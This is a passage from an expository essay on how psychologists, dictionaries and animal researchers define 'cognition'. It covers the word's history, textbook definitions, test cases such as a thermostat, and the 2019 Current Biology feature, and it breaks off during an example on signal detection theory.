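# What "cognition" means in psychology, neuroscience and philosophy of mind

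## What would count as a technical definition, and where does the word come from?

Cognition is the general name for the processes by which a person or animal acquires, stores and uses knowledge. The usual examples are attention, memory, language, reasoning and decision-making, and many lists add perception. Psychologists, neuroscientists, linguists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence all study it.

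Researchers have written many technical definitions of "cognition" and agreed on none of them. In *Mill and Mental Phenomena* (2013), Bistricky called the lack of an accepted answer to "what is cognition?" a core problem of cognitive science. In *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution* (2013), Abramson complained that psychologists have no accepted criteria for deciding which behaviour is cognitive. In *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), eleven researchers each explained what they understood by the term, and the philosopher Tim Bayne doubted that it has a single stable meaning.

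"Cognition" has at least two well-established scientific senses. In the narrow sense, it is thinking, reasoning and knowing, as opposed to perception, emotion and the control of movement. In the broad sense, it is everything that cognitive science studies, including perception and emotion. In *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, the philosopher Gough (2023) sets the narrow sense aside before discussing which living things are cognitive, because that debate uses the broad one.

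### Kinds of definition

Whether "cognition" has a technical definition depends partly on what one expects a definition to do. A theorist can stipulate what a word will mean within a theory. In mechanics, "work" means force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, so a traveller who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, even if their arm gets tired. Nobody can refute a stipulation, but a careless one can turn an empirical claim into a truism. In an example Gough describes, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the capacities people already call cognitive generally help organisms deal with complex environments. That claim might be false. If a theorist instead defines cognition as whatever organisms use to deal with complex environments, the same sentence becomes true by definition, and no observation can support or refute it.

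An operational definition ties a word to a measuring procedure. On the Mohs scale, for example, one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other. Psychology's best-known example is intelligence. Miller (2003) recalled in *The cognitive revolution* that for American experimenters of the 1940s "intelligence became what intelligence tests test". Such a definition is valuable because two laboratories can apply it and reach the same result. But nobody can then ask whether the test measures intelligence well, because the test defines what intelligence is. *Cognition* (Costall, 2023), a polemic against the word, quotes a writer who asked colleagues what cognition meant and got answers that were either confusing or "operationally precise but circular".

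Philosophers have usually wanted something stronger, a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. Information processing, a natural first candidate for defining cognition, may be necessary but is not sufficient. Bistricky explains that the body processes information when it regulates its temperature or blood sugar, and few people would call that cognition. Philosophers call a set of conditions that is true of all cognitive processes, and of nothing else, a "mark of the cognitive".

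Gold is also the standard example of a natural kind, a grouping that reflects a real division in the world and supports scientific generalisations. What a chemist learns about the melting point of one pure sample holds for the next. Weeds are not a natural kind, because gardeners group them by what they do not want in a flower bed. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before chemists found out what gold was. If cognition is a natural kind, research might likewise uncover its definition; otherwise, somebody has to choose one. According to Costall, many psychologists assume without argument that cognition is a natural kind. Gough mostly avoids the term "natural kind", arguing that philosophers define it in so many ways that it confuses more than it clarifies.

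A cluster account ties a term to properties that tend to occur together, without requiring any one of them. Living things typically grow, metabolise, reproduce and respond to their surroundings. Most mules cannot reproduce, but they have the other properties, and biologists readily call them alive. Biologists are less sure about viruses, which have fewer of the properties. This leaves the term without a sharp boundary, which need not be a problem for a science. In Bayne and colleagues, Bayne points out that "gene" and "species" are among the most useful terms in biology and have no clear definitions either. Bayne adds that any definition of cognition will probably involve some stipulation, so in practice these kinds of definition mix.

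### The word before cognitive science

The Latin verb *cognoscere* means "to get to know", and according to Merriam-Webster's *Cognition* it shares an Indo-European root with the English word "know". The entry *Cognitioun* (1937) in A Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue dates a rare Middle English form, *cognycyoun*, to 1447. In Scots the word meant knowledge. It also had a legal sense, which became common after 1550, of a court's knowledge of a matter or the inquiry by which the court gets that knowledge, but neither sense refers to a mechanism in the head.

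The word "cognition" came into psychology as one of a set of three terms. Costall quotes the psychologist Ernest Hilgard, who wrote that for two hundred years many psychologists took for granted a division of the mind into cognition, affection (feeling, now usually "affect") and conation (willing or striving). For example, a walker who meets a snake recognises it as an adder (cognition), feels afraid (affect) and resolves to step back (conation). Hilgard noted that psychologists disagreed about whether these were separate faculties or only a convenient way of sorting mental activity. According to *The Triad in Psychology*, the division had been generally accepted since Kant, who had borrowed it from earlier philosophers.

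Within this scheme, "cognition" excluded feeling and willing but did not obviously exclude perception. Costall cites an early textbook, R. Jardine's *Elements of the Psychology of Cognition*, which uses the word for every mental state that makes known in consciousness some activity of the mind or some external quality or object. Seeing that an apple is red would qualify. The narrow sense now in use, which contrasts cognition with perception as well as emotion, was therefore not simply inherited. Jardine also required cognition to be conscious, a condition that most later psychologists dropped.

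### How cognitive science got its name

In the early twentieth century, a group of experimental psychologists called behaviourists rejected this vocabulary. They argued that nobody can publicly observe a mental event, so a scientific psychology must study behaviour. In 1913 their leader, John B. Watson, looked forward to a psychology that would never use terms such as "consciousness", "mental states" or "mind" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*). Miller, who entered graduate school at Harvard in the early 1940s, learned to use the approved terms, saying "discrimination" for perception, "learning" for memory and "verbal behavior" for language.

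"Cognition" was rare in those decades, even compared with other mental words. Green (1996) found 199 works listed under it in the index of *Psychological Abstracts* for 1927 to 1960, 157 of them from 1950 or later. The entries took up a column and a half, compared with seven columns for "thinking" and thirty for "learning". Much of the revival came from social psychology. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), for instance, dealt with conflicts among the things people know about themselves, their behaviour and their surroundings. Green found that Festinger never fully settled whether these items had to be true or false, or whether all cognition was knowledge.

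In a 1951 handbook chapter that Costall discusses at length, Robert Leeper gave a definition that looks surprisingly modern. He counted as cognitive all the means by which individuals represent anything to themselves or use those representations to guide behaviour. He considered requiring consciousness but decided against it, because experiments on thought had suggested that cognition could be unconscious. Costall thinks an ambiguity in this definition has caused trouble ever since. As the description of a field, it covers only the parts of life in which people plainly represent things, such as planning a route or classifying plants. But it can also be read as an approach, and then it has no limit, because a psychologist can try to explain almost any behaviour by positing representations behind it.

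By the mid-1950s Miller and others had concluded that behaviourism could not succeed, and that psychology would need mental concepts to explain its behavioural data. They were still reluctant to speak of "mentalism", Miller recalled, "so we talked about cognition instead". In 1960 Miller and Jerome Bruner founded the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard, where Bruner's group had already been calling itself the Cognition Project. Other places used other names, such as "information-processing psychology" at Carnegie-Mellon. According to the historian of cognitive science Margaret Boden, whose account Gough reports, the name changed gradually from "computer simulation" in the 1950s to "cognitive studies" from the early 1960s and "cognitive science" by the mid-1970s. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped settle the name in 1976, when it chose "cognitive science" for a funding programme meant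 to bridge the gap between brain and mind.

The founders had thus taken a word that officially left emotion out, though on Boden's account none of them wanted to leave it out of the field. They wanted a contrast with behaviourism and a name that sounded less empty than "mental". Miller, whom Green quotes, recalled that nobody was deliberately excluding emotion or conation, but that "mental psychology" seemed "terribly redundant". The early research also fits this account. According to the encyclopedia article *Cognitive Science*, researchers doing early computational work in the 1960s studied the role of emotion in problem solving and neurosis, but the topic was then largely dropped because it was too hard. The article has a section headed "Cognitive Science Is about More than Cognition", which makes sense only if "cognition" keeps its older, narrower meaning while the field covers more.

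Green argues that one group did mean to keep emotion out. In the 1930s, "noncognitivist" moral philosophers held that a sentence such as "Killing is wrong" is neither true nor false and only expresses a feeling. "Cognitive" in that debate meant capable of being true or false, and philosophers of science soon used it in the same way. Philosophers of mind such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had absorbed this tradition. Green claims that they and others applied the word to the mind to bring back beliefs and desires, which logic can handle, without the private sensations and feelings that earlier psychologists had argued about fruitlessly. By this standard, much of what psychologists now study as cognition, such as mental imagery, is not cognitive.

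This definition is precise and has a real history, but desires are not true or false, so Green has to extend the test to states that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy. The evidence about what the philosophers intended also comes mostly from their intellectual background, whereas for the psychologists we have Miller's testimony, though from memory. Green concedes that the strict meaning never took hold in psychology. The textbooks followed Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 definition includes nearly everything a human being does.

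Some psychologists thought the word had little content of its own. Donald Hebb, in a presidential address to the American Psychological Association that Costall quotes, said that "cognitive" referred to the features of behaviour that do not fit the stimulus-response formula and, as far as one could discover, to nothing else. The word nevertheless came to cover more topics, and William Kessen later complained that friendship had become "social cognition", that emotion had become a form of problem-solving, and that cognition had turned into "an apparently insatiable giant". In Gough's calmer account, a series of historical accidents attached an old word to a new concept, whose purpose is to pick out whatever cognitive science studies.

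### Information, representation and computation

Most of the newer definitions use terms that psychologists took from engineering, logic and computer science, such as "information" and "information processing". For example, nerve endings in an animal's skin fire at a rate that varies with temperature, so their firing carries information about temperature. Information processing is the transformation of such signals into forms that guide later processing or action. In the simplest case, the firing makes a cold animal shiver.

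A representation is an internal state that can stand for something correctly or incorrectly. Menthol on warm skin makes cold-sensitive nerve endings fire, and if the animal then enters a state that stands for cold, that state is incorrect. Bistricky, following the philosopher Fred Adams, contrasts representations with natural signs such as rustling leaves, which may indicate wind but cannot misrepresent it. The form of a representation also affects what an animal can do. The psychologist Richard Byrne, in Bayne and colleagues, points out that an animal that registers cold only as something unpleasant can learn to avoid places where it felt cold. If it represents cold as a point on a scale that runs up to very hot, it can also find ways to move up the scale, such as exercising or huddling.

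Computation, roughly, is the transformation of such states according to a rule. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, and the animal is at 3 but is comfortable at 6, so the gap is 6 − 3 = 3. If huddling is worth one point and exercise four, a rule that selects an option large enough to close the gap selects exercise. The hypothesis is that the subtraction and the rule correctly describe how states of the animal's nervous system follow one another, without implying that the animal writes out the subtraction.

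"Computation" also lacks an agreed definition. According to *Cognitive Science*, Alan Turing's definition from the 1930s is the only really clear one, yet researchers in artificial intelligence use several others. The *Review of Margaret Boden, 'Mind as Machine'* counts nine senses of the word in a single exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker and Fodor. Anyone who defines cognition as a kind of computation must therefore also say which sense they mean.

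A process is cognitive because of what it does, for example with information, and conscious only if some experience goes with it. Byrne's definition in Bayne and colleagues therefore covers the acquisition, storage, retrieval and processing of information, whether or not any of it is conscious. Bistricky gives the example of a person who detects a trace of anger in someone's face without being aware of it and decides to keep away.

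## How do dictionaries and textbooks define cognition?

General dictionaries mostly define cognition as knowing, or as the process of getting knowledge. The best-known textbook definitions instead describe it as the processing of information. These definitions don't cover the same things. A smoke alarm, for example, processes information about the air, but few people would say it knows that something is burning.

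### General dictionaries

Merriam-Webster's main entry defines cognition as "cognitive mental processes", which helps only a reader who already knows what "cognitive" means. The children's entry, "the act or process of knowing", is more informative. The medical entry repeats the main definition and adds "a conscious intellectual act", the only one of the dictionary's senses that includes consciousness.

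The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines cognition as "the process by which knowledge and understanding is developed in the mind". The online encyclopedia Citizendium quotes three larger dictionaries, two of which differ on how much the term covers. The Oxford English Dictionary defines cognition as "the action or faculty of knowing taken in its widest sense", which includes sensation and perception. Webster's Third New International Dictionary gives a more specific sense, the intellectual process of gaining knowledge about perceptions or ideas. Seeing a red apple is cognition by the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, but under Webster's more specific sense it seems more like material for cognition.

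Both of these dictionaries keep the old division of the mind into cognition, feeling and willing, so neither matches the broad sense of "cognition", which includes emotion. The Oxford definition includes perception, so it does not match the narrow sense either.

Dictionaries also record that "a cognition" can be a product, such as a single thought or perception. Merriam-Webster gives the phrase "conflict between cognitions", which could describe the state of a smoker who believes that smoking kills. In another of its examples, "A concussion impaired the patient's cognition", the word seems to mean an ability. Many English nouns vary in this way ("building" can mean an activity or a house), but two researchers who both say "cognition" may mean different kinds of thing.

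### Specialist reference works

The American Psychological Association's *APA Dictionary of Psychology* defines cognition as "all forms of knowing and awareness", according to the Center for Contemplative Research's *cognition (Sixfold Matrix factor)*. Its examples include perceiving, remembering, reasoning, imagining and problem solving. The entry also keeps the three-part division, which treats emotion as separate from cognition.

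Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH, is the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research papers. It defines cognition as an "intellectual or mental process whereby an organism obtains knowledge". The terms it lists under cognition include comprehension, imagination, intuition and consciousness. But it places learning, perception and thinking beside cognition, as separate mental processes. This seems inconsistent with the definition, since learning is the most obvious way for an organism to obtain knowledge.

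A copy of the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that biologists use to describe what genes do, arranges the terms differently. It lists "learning or memory" and "sensory processing" under cognition, and cognition under nervous system processes. Its definition of cognition also requires a mind and awareness. Neither arrangement is good evidence about what cognition is, because both vocabularies exist to help people find and label research. They do show that two biomedical institutions adopted different working definitions.

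Some reference works define cognition mostly by example. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary for the public lists thinking, learning, remembering, being aware of one's surroundings and using judgment. A patient who wants to know what a drug might affect needs little more than this, but the list doesn't help readers decide whether other processes, such as recognising a melody, count as cognition.

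Arthur Reber's entry in the *Dictionary of Psychology* (1995), which the French research thesaurus Loterre quotes in full, is the most candid about how vague the term is. Reber calls cognition a "broad (almost unspecifiably so) term", traditionally used for activities such as thinking and reasoning. He says most psychologists have applied it to mental "behaviors" of an abstract nature that involve symbolising, insight, expectancy, complex rule use, imagery, belief "and so forth". Only the phrase "of an abstract nature" resembles a criterion, and it suggests the narrow sense. The list is open-ended, and Reber doesn't explain what its examples have in common.

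### Neisser and Shettleworth

The best-known textbook definition is in Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which uses "cognition" for all processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". In reading, for example, cognition includes every process that turns the shifting pattern of light on the retina into words, an understood sentence and perhaps a memory. The definition also covers mental images and hallucinations, which occur without any relevant stimulus. On this view, sensation, perception, recall and thinking are all stages or aspects of cognition.

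Neisser called this definition "sweeping" and accepted that it makes every psychological phenomenon a cognitive one. He distinguished cognitive psychology by the kind of explanation it looks for. Someone who runs for a bus might explain it by saying "I wanted to get home" or "it looked as if the bus was leaving". A psychologist of motivation can study the runner's wants and needs, and a cognitive psychologist can study the same run to find out why the bus looked as if it was leaving.

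The definition also helped to answer the many psychologists who had doubted that a theory of mental transformations was about anything, because nobody could say what was being transformed. Neisser answered that it was information. A computer program is only a series of instructions for handling symbols, yet it controls physical machinery, so it was not mysterious to suppose that people process information too.

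Most researchers who study animals use a definition by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, according to Healy's *The face of animal cognition*. *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* (Nakajima, 2024) quotes one version, which defines cognition as the mechanisms animals use to "acquire, process, store, and act on information" from their surroundings. Shettleworth names perception, learning, memory and decision-making as examples. Healy quotes a 2001 version in which the information comes in through the senses and the animal decides to act on it.

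This definition is broad enough that a biologist can use it to compare how bees and crows find their way home without first deciding whether either animal thinks. Critics such as Lars Chittka, in Bayne and colleagues, object to this breadth.

Other writers on animals have both broadened and narrowed the definition. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) define cognition as adaptive information processing "in the broadest sense", however simple the internal processes are. They want to avoid ranking species by how closely their abilities resemble human ones. But they add that flexible behaviour that does not rely only on innate or learned strategies is what matters to them, though their definition does not require this.

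The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines cognition much as Shettleworth does but specifies "mental mechanisms", and it treats the flexible, goal-directed use of information as a basic function of cognition. Menzel (2013), in *Learning, Memory, and Cognition*, requires more of cognition. It must integrate many forms of memory, create internal representations of the world and let an animal choose between actions by their expected outcomes. Menzel attributes all of this to a nervous system, though the resulting knowledge can remain implicit.

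| Definition | What cognition is | Criterion or examples? | What the wording mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster, main entry | "Mental processes" of a cognitive kind | Neither; it repeats the term as an adjective | Mind |
| Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary | Developing knowledge and understanding | Criterion | Mind |
| APA Dictionary | Knowing and awareness | Criterion with examples | Mind, awareness |
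| MeSH | Obtaining knowledge | Criterion | Mind, organism |
| Reber | Abstract mental activity | Mostly examples | Mind |
| Neisser | Processing sensory input | Criterion | Senses |
| Shettleworth | Processing information | Criterion with examples | Animals; also the senses in the 2001 version |

### Three test cases

Three simple cases show how much these differences matter.

- **Mental arithmetic.** A person multiplies 17 by 6 in their head, working out that 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, and adding them to get 102.
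- **Edge detection.** Cells early in the visual system respond to sharp changes in brightness. Suppose six neighbouring points in an image have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the 40 marks an edge. The real process is more complicated, but it too goes on without the person noticing.
- **A thermostat.** A metal strip bends as a room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating.

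| Definition | Mental arithmetic | Edge detection | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merriam-Webster, main entry | Yes | Unclear: is it "mental"? | No, if it has no mental processes |
| Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary | Yes | Unclear: is it part of developing knowledge? | No, if it has no mind |
| APA Dictionary | Yes | Unclear: it serves perception, but without awareness | No, if it neither knows nor is aware |
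| MeSH | Yes, if the answer is new knowledge | Unclear: does one stage of seeing "obtain knowledge"? | No: it is not an organism |
| Reber | Yes | Probably not: it is not abstract | No, if it has no mental processes |
| Neisser | Yes | Yes | Unclear: is its input "sensory"? |
| Shettleworth | Yes | Yes | No: it is not an animal |

Every definition covers mental arithmetic, but some fit it less well than one would expect. MeSH defines cognition as obtaining knowledge. Taken literally, this leaves out using knowledge one already has, such as recalling that 7 × 6 = 42, and arithmetic mostly consists of such use. Shettleworth's definition refers to information from the environment, but someone can multiply two numbers they have just made up. The definition covers this case only because the person learned about numbers from the environment at some point.

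The definitions differ most clearly on edge detection. People know that there is a cup on the table, but they do not normally know the differences in brightness that their visual system used to find its outline. A knowledge-based definition could still include edge detection by counting everything that contributes to knowledge of the cup, but it would then also include the focusing of light by the lens of the eye, which nobody calls a cognitive process. Neisser avoids this problem by starting from the pattern of light on the retina, after the lens has focused it. On his definition, everything the visual system then does with that pattern is cognition, including edge detection.

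Counting edge detection as cognition creates a problem of terminology for perception researchers. David Brainard, who studies vision, explains in Bayne and colleagues that these researchers try to measure perception separately from cognitive processes such as memory and decision-making. If perception is itself a kind of cognition, as it is for Neisser and Shettleworth, these researchers need another word for the processes they are trying to exclude.

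Most of the definitions exclude the thermostat, but for reasons that have little to do with how it works. Shettleworth's, for example, covers only animals. If it covered all systems, it would still exclude a simple thermostat, which acquires information about temperature, processes it and acts on it but doesn't store it. It would include a newer model that also records each day's temperatures and adjusts the heating schedule.

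Limiting the definition to animals is reasonable for people who study animals, since it marks out their subject. But nobody can use the definition to argue that machines or plants lack cognition, because it excludes them from the start. Nakajima describes Shettleworth's definition as covering plants and single-celled organisms, but the word "animals" excludes both.

Neisser's definition does not mention people or animals, so a reader has to decide whether the metal strip in a thermostat receives "sensory input". Neisser's comparison with a telephone suggests a way to exclude the thermostat. People attend to some information and ignore the rest, whereas a telephone cannot pick out the parts of a message that matter. A simple thermostat is unselective too. But selection is not part of the definition, so a reader who wants to exclude the thermostat for this reason has to add it.

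### Knowledge, mind and information

Several of the verdicts are unclear because the definitions use words without explaining them. Citizendium quotes three dictionaries and remarks that a reader must already understand "knowledge" to learn from them what "cognition" means.

Philosophers usually hold that a person can know only what is true. Someone who works out 17 × 6 and gets 112 has not gained knowledge of the product, although they may have followed almost the same steps as someone who got it right. A psychologist would study both calculations as cognition, and would probably find the mistaken one more revealing. The Oxford definition can include the mistake if "the process by which knowledge is developed" means a process that normally leads to knowledge, but then someone has to specify how often the process must succeed and in what conditions.

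"Mental" causes a similar difficulty. It excludes the thermostat only for someone who has already concluded that thermostats have no mental processes. Disputes over a simple animal or a machine are usually about whether it has mental processes.

"Information" looks more scientific, and in one sense it has an exact definition. Neisser explains that for the mathematician Claude Shannon, information is the narrowing down of alternatives, which engineers measure in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If a room is equally likely to be above or below 19 °C, and a thermostat's switch reliably shows which, the switch carries one bit of information about the temperature, so the thermostat has information in this sense.

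But Neisser thought that measuring mental processes in bits had proved unfruitful, even for promising topics such as reaction time and memory span. Cognitive psychologists therefore kept the word "information" but largely stopped using bits, the measure that had given it an exact meaning.

The word "information" also has other meanings. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, uses both Shannon's concept and an older one, in which a thing's form embodies everything needed to reproduce it. In this older sense, a motorbike contains a great deal of information even when nobody is sending or receiving a message.

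Nakajima points out that if "information" means knowledge, Shettleworth's definition becomes circular, because it explains cognition as the acquisition and use of knowledge. Nakajima instead defines cognition in more basic terms, as any change of state in relation to something outside. Under this definition, the thermostat and a billiard ball both qualify, and a stone "cognizes" the hand that pushes it. This is a clear stipulation, and Nakajima warns readers not to confuse it with the meaning of "cognition" in other fields. But a definition that applies to every stone no longer helps a psychologist pick out what to study, and Nakajima has to introduce a further category, "semiotic cognition", for the processes closest to the ordinary meaning. These processes work through signs, as when a cat sees a mouse and runs towards it.

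### What a dictionary entry can settle

Quoting a dictionary doesn't settle an argument about cognition, though people sometimes try it. If a botanist says that a plant has cognition and a critic replies that cognition is by definition a mental process, the critic has shown at most that the botanist is using the word in an unusual way.

Robb's *On definitions* distinguishes descriptive definitions, which report how people use a term, from prescriptive ones, which propose how people should use it. One of Robb's examples is "planet". For astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy, planets were bodies that wandered across the sky, so the Earth was not one of them. A dictionary that accurately recorded that usage would not have been evidence against Copernicus, whose theory gave astronomers a good reason to change the usage.

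According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two dictionaries can explain a word's meaning equally well while giving different information about it. The differences between Merriam-Webster and Oxford are therefore weak evidence that anyone is confused about cognition. The encyclopedia adds that a philosopher looking for a definition of knowledge does not want a better dictionary entry for "know". Similarly, someone who wants to find out what all cognitive processes have in common is not looking for a better dictionary entry for "cognition".

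Dictionaries are still good evidence of how people ordinarily use the word, and so of when a researcher has departed from that usage. Merriam-Webster's recent examples include a study that assessed people's "cognition, memory and executive function", as if memory were separate from cognition, and a *Wired* article about the long effort to give computers "humanlike cognition". The *Wired* writer evidently saw no contradiction in applying the word to a machine. Merriam-Webster compiles these examples automatically, so they can show that a usage exists but not how common it is.

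The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary marks "cognition" as a term from psychology, and the Oxford English Dictionary marks its main sense as philosophical. Their editors evidently regard it as a specialist word, even though they define it in everyday words.

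## Do researchers mean the same thing by the word?

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "cognition", and many of them know it. The best evidence is a 2019 feature in *Current Biology* in which Bayne and colleagues each explained the term. The editor, Geoffrey North, invited the contributions because biologists kept arguing over questions such as whether plants can have cognition without a nervous system, and whether rooks that drop stones into a tube of water to bring a worm within reach "know" that sinking objects displace water.

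### The eleven answers

Three of the contributors use the word for information processing in general. Jennifer Mather, who studies octopuses, and the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf both start from Neisser's definition, and Richard Byrne's is about as broad. Mather thinks researchers need a definition this general to compare very different animals. Suddendorf points out that it counts associative learning as cognition, such as when an animal learns that a sound precedes food. Many people who study animals instead treat associative learning as the alternative to cognition, and one that an experimenter has to rule out.

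Byrne thinks such experiments are a mistake. In Byrne's view, "cognition" names an approach in which researchers ask what information an animal represents and what it can do with that information. Asking whether an animal solved a problem "cognitively" or "by learning" is then like asking whether apples fall because of Newtonian or quantum mechanics.

Four contributors want a narrower definition. Tim Bayne holds that a process is cognitive to the extent that it uses concepts. He takes concepts to be recombinable, so if Juliette can think that the lion wants to eat her, she must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion. He also takes them to be independent of the stimulus, so she must be able to think about lions when there are none around.

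Lars Chittka, who studies bees, requires "offline processing" for cognition, meaning neural processing that does more than track what the senses are taking in. An animal meets this requirement if it learns a shape through one sense and recognises it through another. Passing a counting test may not be enough, because some animals can pass by scanning the items in a fixed sequence, without any grasp of number. Chittka objects that broader definitions let researchers make fashionable claims. Speaking of cognition in plants suggests some kind of thinking, when the evidence shows only information processing.

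Chittka admits that there is no clear line between cognition and simpler processes. The same neural circuits can support both simple associative learning and solving the "exclusive or" problem. In one version of this problem, a bee gets sugar for odour A and for odour B, but not for the two together. A bee that only added up what it had learned about each odour would fail, because it would expect the mixture to be more rewarding than either odour alone.

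The neuroscientist Michael Shadlen thinks neuroscience can manage without a precise definition of cognition as long as it recognises the basic features, which are flexibility, contingency and "freedom from immediacy". The last of these means that the neural processes behind cognition do not depend on moment-by-moment changes in the surroundings and do not control the muscles in real time. Barbara Webb, who works on insects and robots, defines cognition as the ability to use a model.

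These four proposals all require some independence from what is in front of the animal, but they do not count the same processes as cognitive. Suppose Juliette sees a lion, recognises it and runs. Bayne can count the recognition as cognitive, because people also apply concepts to things they can see. Webb excludes simple evasion of something the animal can perceive.

Of the other four contributors, David Brainard approaches cognition through perception, Cecilia Heyes distinguishes two uses of the word, and Bence Ölveczky would rather stop using it. Nicky Clayton says that researchers who study animals contrast cognition, such as flexible problem solving that transfers to new situations, with associative learning and built-in rules. Clayton adds that the same behaviour can involve both.

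Readers have even summarised the feature differently. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, report that most contributors explicitly mentioned the importance of mental representation, while Nakajima takes "information" to be the key term. Barton and Barrett's "most" seems an overstatement. Bayne and Byrne build representation into their accounts, and Webb's models arguably count as representations, but Mather, Suddendorf and Shadlen offer definitions or criteria that do not mention it.

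### Webb's rat

Of the narrower proposals, Webb's is the easiest to turn into an experiment. In Bayne and colleagues, Webb first suggests reserving the word "cognition" for actions directed at a goal that the animal cannot currently perceive. This excludes a cricket walking towards a mate's song, and an animal avoiding an odour because it once came with a shock. But simple links between stimulus and action can produce behaviour that looks thoughtful, so Webb also wants a criterion based on the mechanism, and takes one from artificial intelligence research on reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment).

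A learner under "model-free" control stores a value for each action in each situation, which estimates the action's long-run reward, and picks the action with the highest value. A learner under "model-based" control stores what each action leads to and chooses by looking ahead through possible sequences of actions and outcomes.

Suppose a rat comes to a junction in a maze. The left passage leads to a white box with a piece of cheese, worth 10 to the rat, and the right passage leads to a black box with a crumb, worth 2. After many runs, a model-free rat has stored the values 10 for turning left and 2 for turning right. A model-based rat has stored which box each passage leads to and what each box contains. Both rats turn left, so nobody can tell them apart by watching.

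The experimenter now replaces the crumb in the black box with the cheese, leaves the white box empty, and lifts each rat into both boxes to show it the change. Back at the junction, the model-based rat predicts that left leads to the white box and a reward of 0, while right leads to the black box and a reward of 10, so it turns right at once.

The model-free rat turns left. It has not made either turn since the cheese moved, so its stored values are still 10 for left and 2 for right. If each run moves the stored value halfway towards the reward the rat gets, three unrewarded runs reduce the value of turning left from 10 to 5, then to 2.5 and then to 1.25. That is lower than 2, so the rat turns right on the fourth run.

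Webb would say that only the model-based rat knows what it is doing. The model-free rat is also heading for food it cannot see, so it might meet the requirement of an unseen goal, but it does not meet the requirement of a model. People sometimes act like the model-free rat. By this standard, a commuter who drives to their old office out of habit after it has moved is not using cognition to choose the route, even though they could draw a map of the routes to both buildings.

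The definition classifies ways of controlling an action, and one animal can use both. It is also less demanding than Bayne's, because a rat can meet it by looking ahead through a maze, without showing that it can recombine what it represents as freely as Juliette can.

### Liberals and conservatives

Writing in Bayne and colleagues, Heyes divides researchers into cognition "conservatives" and "liberals". For conservatives, a cognitive process shares something fundamental with the kinds of human thought that people value most. It involves reasoning, works on sentence-like representations such as beliefs and desires, and is usually available to consciousness. For liberals, a process is cognitive if it handles information in an adaptive way and researchers can usefully model it as computation. Heyes is a liberal, and thinks most scientists are too.

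Heyes finds a weakness in each use. The conservative use implies that much work by self-described cognitive scientists, such as research on shoals of fish and swarms of bees, has nothing to do with cognition. The liberal use fits the names of departments and journals but is vague because it depends on the words "information", "computation" and "representation".

Heyes is not much troubled by the vagueness, because the concept of cognition "isn't doing, and doesn't need to do, much scientific work". It is a general term for things such as learning, memory and attention, which researchers define more precisely, and which are themselves general terms for still more precisely defined processes. For example, a researcher who finds that a drug slows the recall of word lists can report exactly that, and the word "cognition" would add nothing. Heyes thinks the word only points towards an area of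 research, as "life" does in biology, and that cognition is, to a first approximation, whatever cognitive scientists study.

The philosopher Mikio Akagi draws a similar distinction in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* (2017). "Highfalutin" cognition is roughly rational thought, the sense used in phrases such as "cognitive control" and "cognitive therapy". "Inclusive" cognition is whatever cognitive science properly studies. Akagi stresses that scientists use both senses, so the distinction is not between a technical meaning and an everyday one.

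Akagi explains how the inclusive sense arose. In the 1920s it would have been bizarre to call a sensation or an emotion cognitive. Early cognitive scientists expected the mind to work more or less as common sense describes it, but they found otherwise. Memory turned out to be several different things, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that human judgment relies on shortcuts and has systematic biases. Many unconscious processes also proved surprisingly sensitive to context. As thought became harder to distinguish from simpler processes, researchers began to call both cognitive.

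The two distinctions mostly coincide. Conservative and highfalutin cognition are both versions of the narrow sense, and liberal and inclusive cognition are both versions of the broad sense. But they can come apart:

- **The narrow uses.** Heyes describes conservative cognition by what it involves, namely reasoning. Akagi says that researchers normally understand highfalutin cognition by what it contrasts with, namely perception and emotion. A rat's habit of pressing a lever for food is not reasoning, but it is not perception or emotion either. The contrast alone therefore doesn't exclude it, although "rational thought" does.
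- **The broad uses.** The liberal use has a criterion, and the inclusive use refers to a field of study. The control of blood sugar seems to meet the liberal criterion, but it is not a usual topic in cognitive science.

Several contributors fit neither camp. Webb's model-based rat need not reason in sentence-like representations or be conscious of anything, so Webb is not a conservative in Heyes's sense. But Webb excludes much adaptive information processing that a liberal would include. "Cognition" therefore has at least two established uses, with several individual proposals in between.

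### Cognition as opposed to perception and emotion

Some experimenters still need the narrow sense. Brainard, for example, tries to keep memory and decision-making out of measurements of perception. This is hard because an experimenter can't observe how an object looks to someone else, only the person's response, which memory and decision-making also affect. In Bayne and colleagues, Brainard describes methods for separating these processes from perception.

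The main one is signal detection theory. Suppose two people have to say whether a faint light appeared. Ana says yes on 84% of the trials with a light and 50% of those without. Ben says yes on 50% of the trials with a light and 16% of those without. Ana detects many more of the lights, but she also reports many that are not there, so her higher detection rate doesn't show that she has better eyesight.

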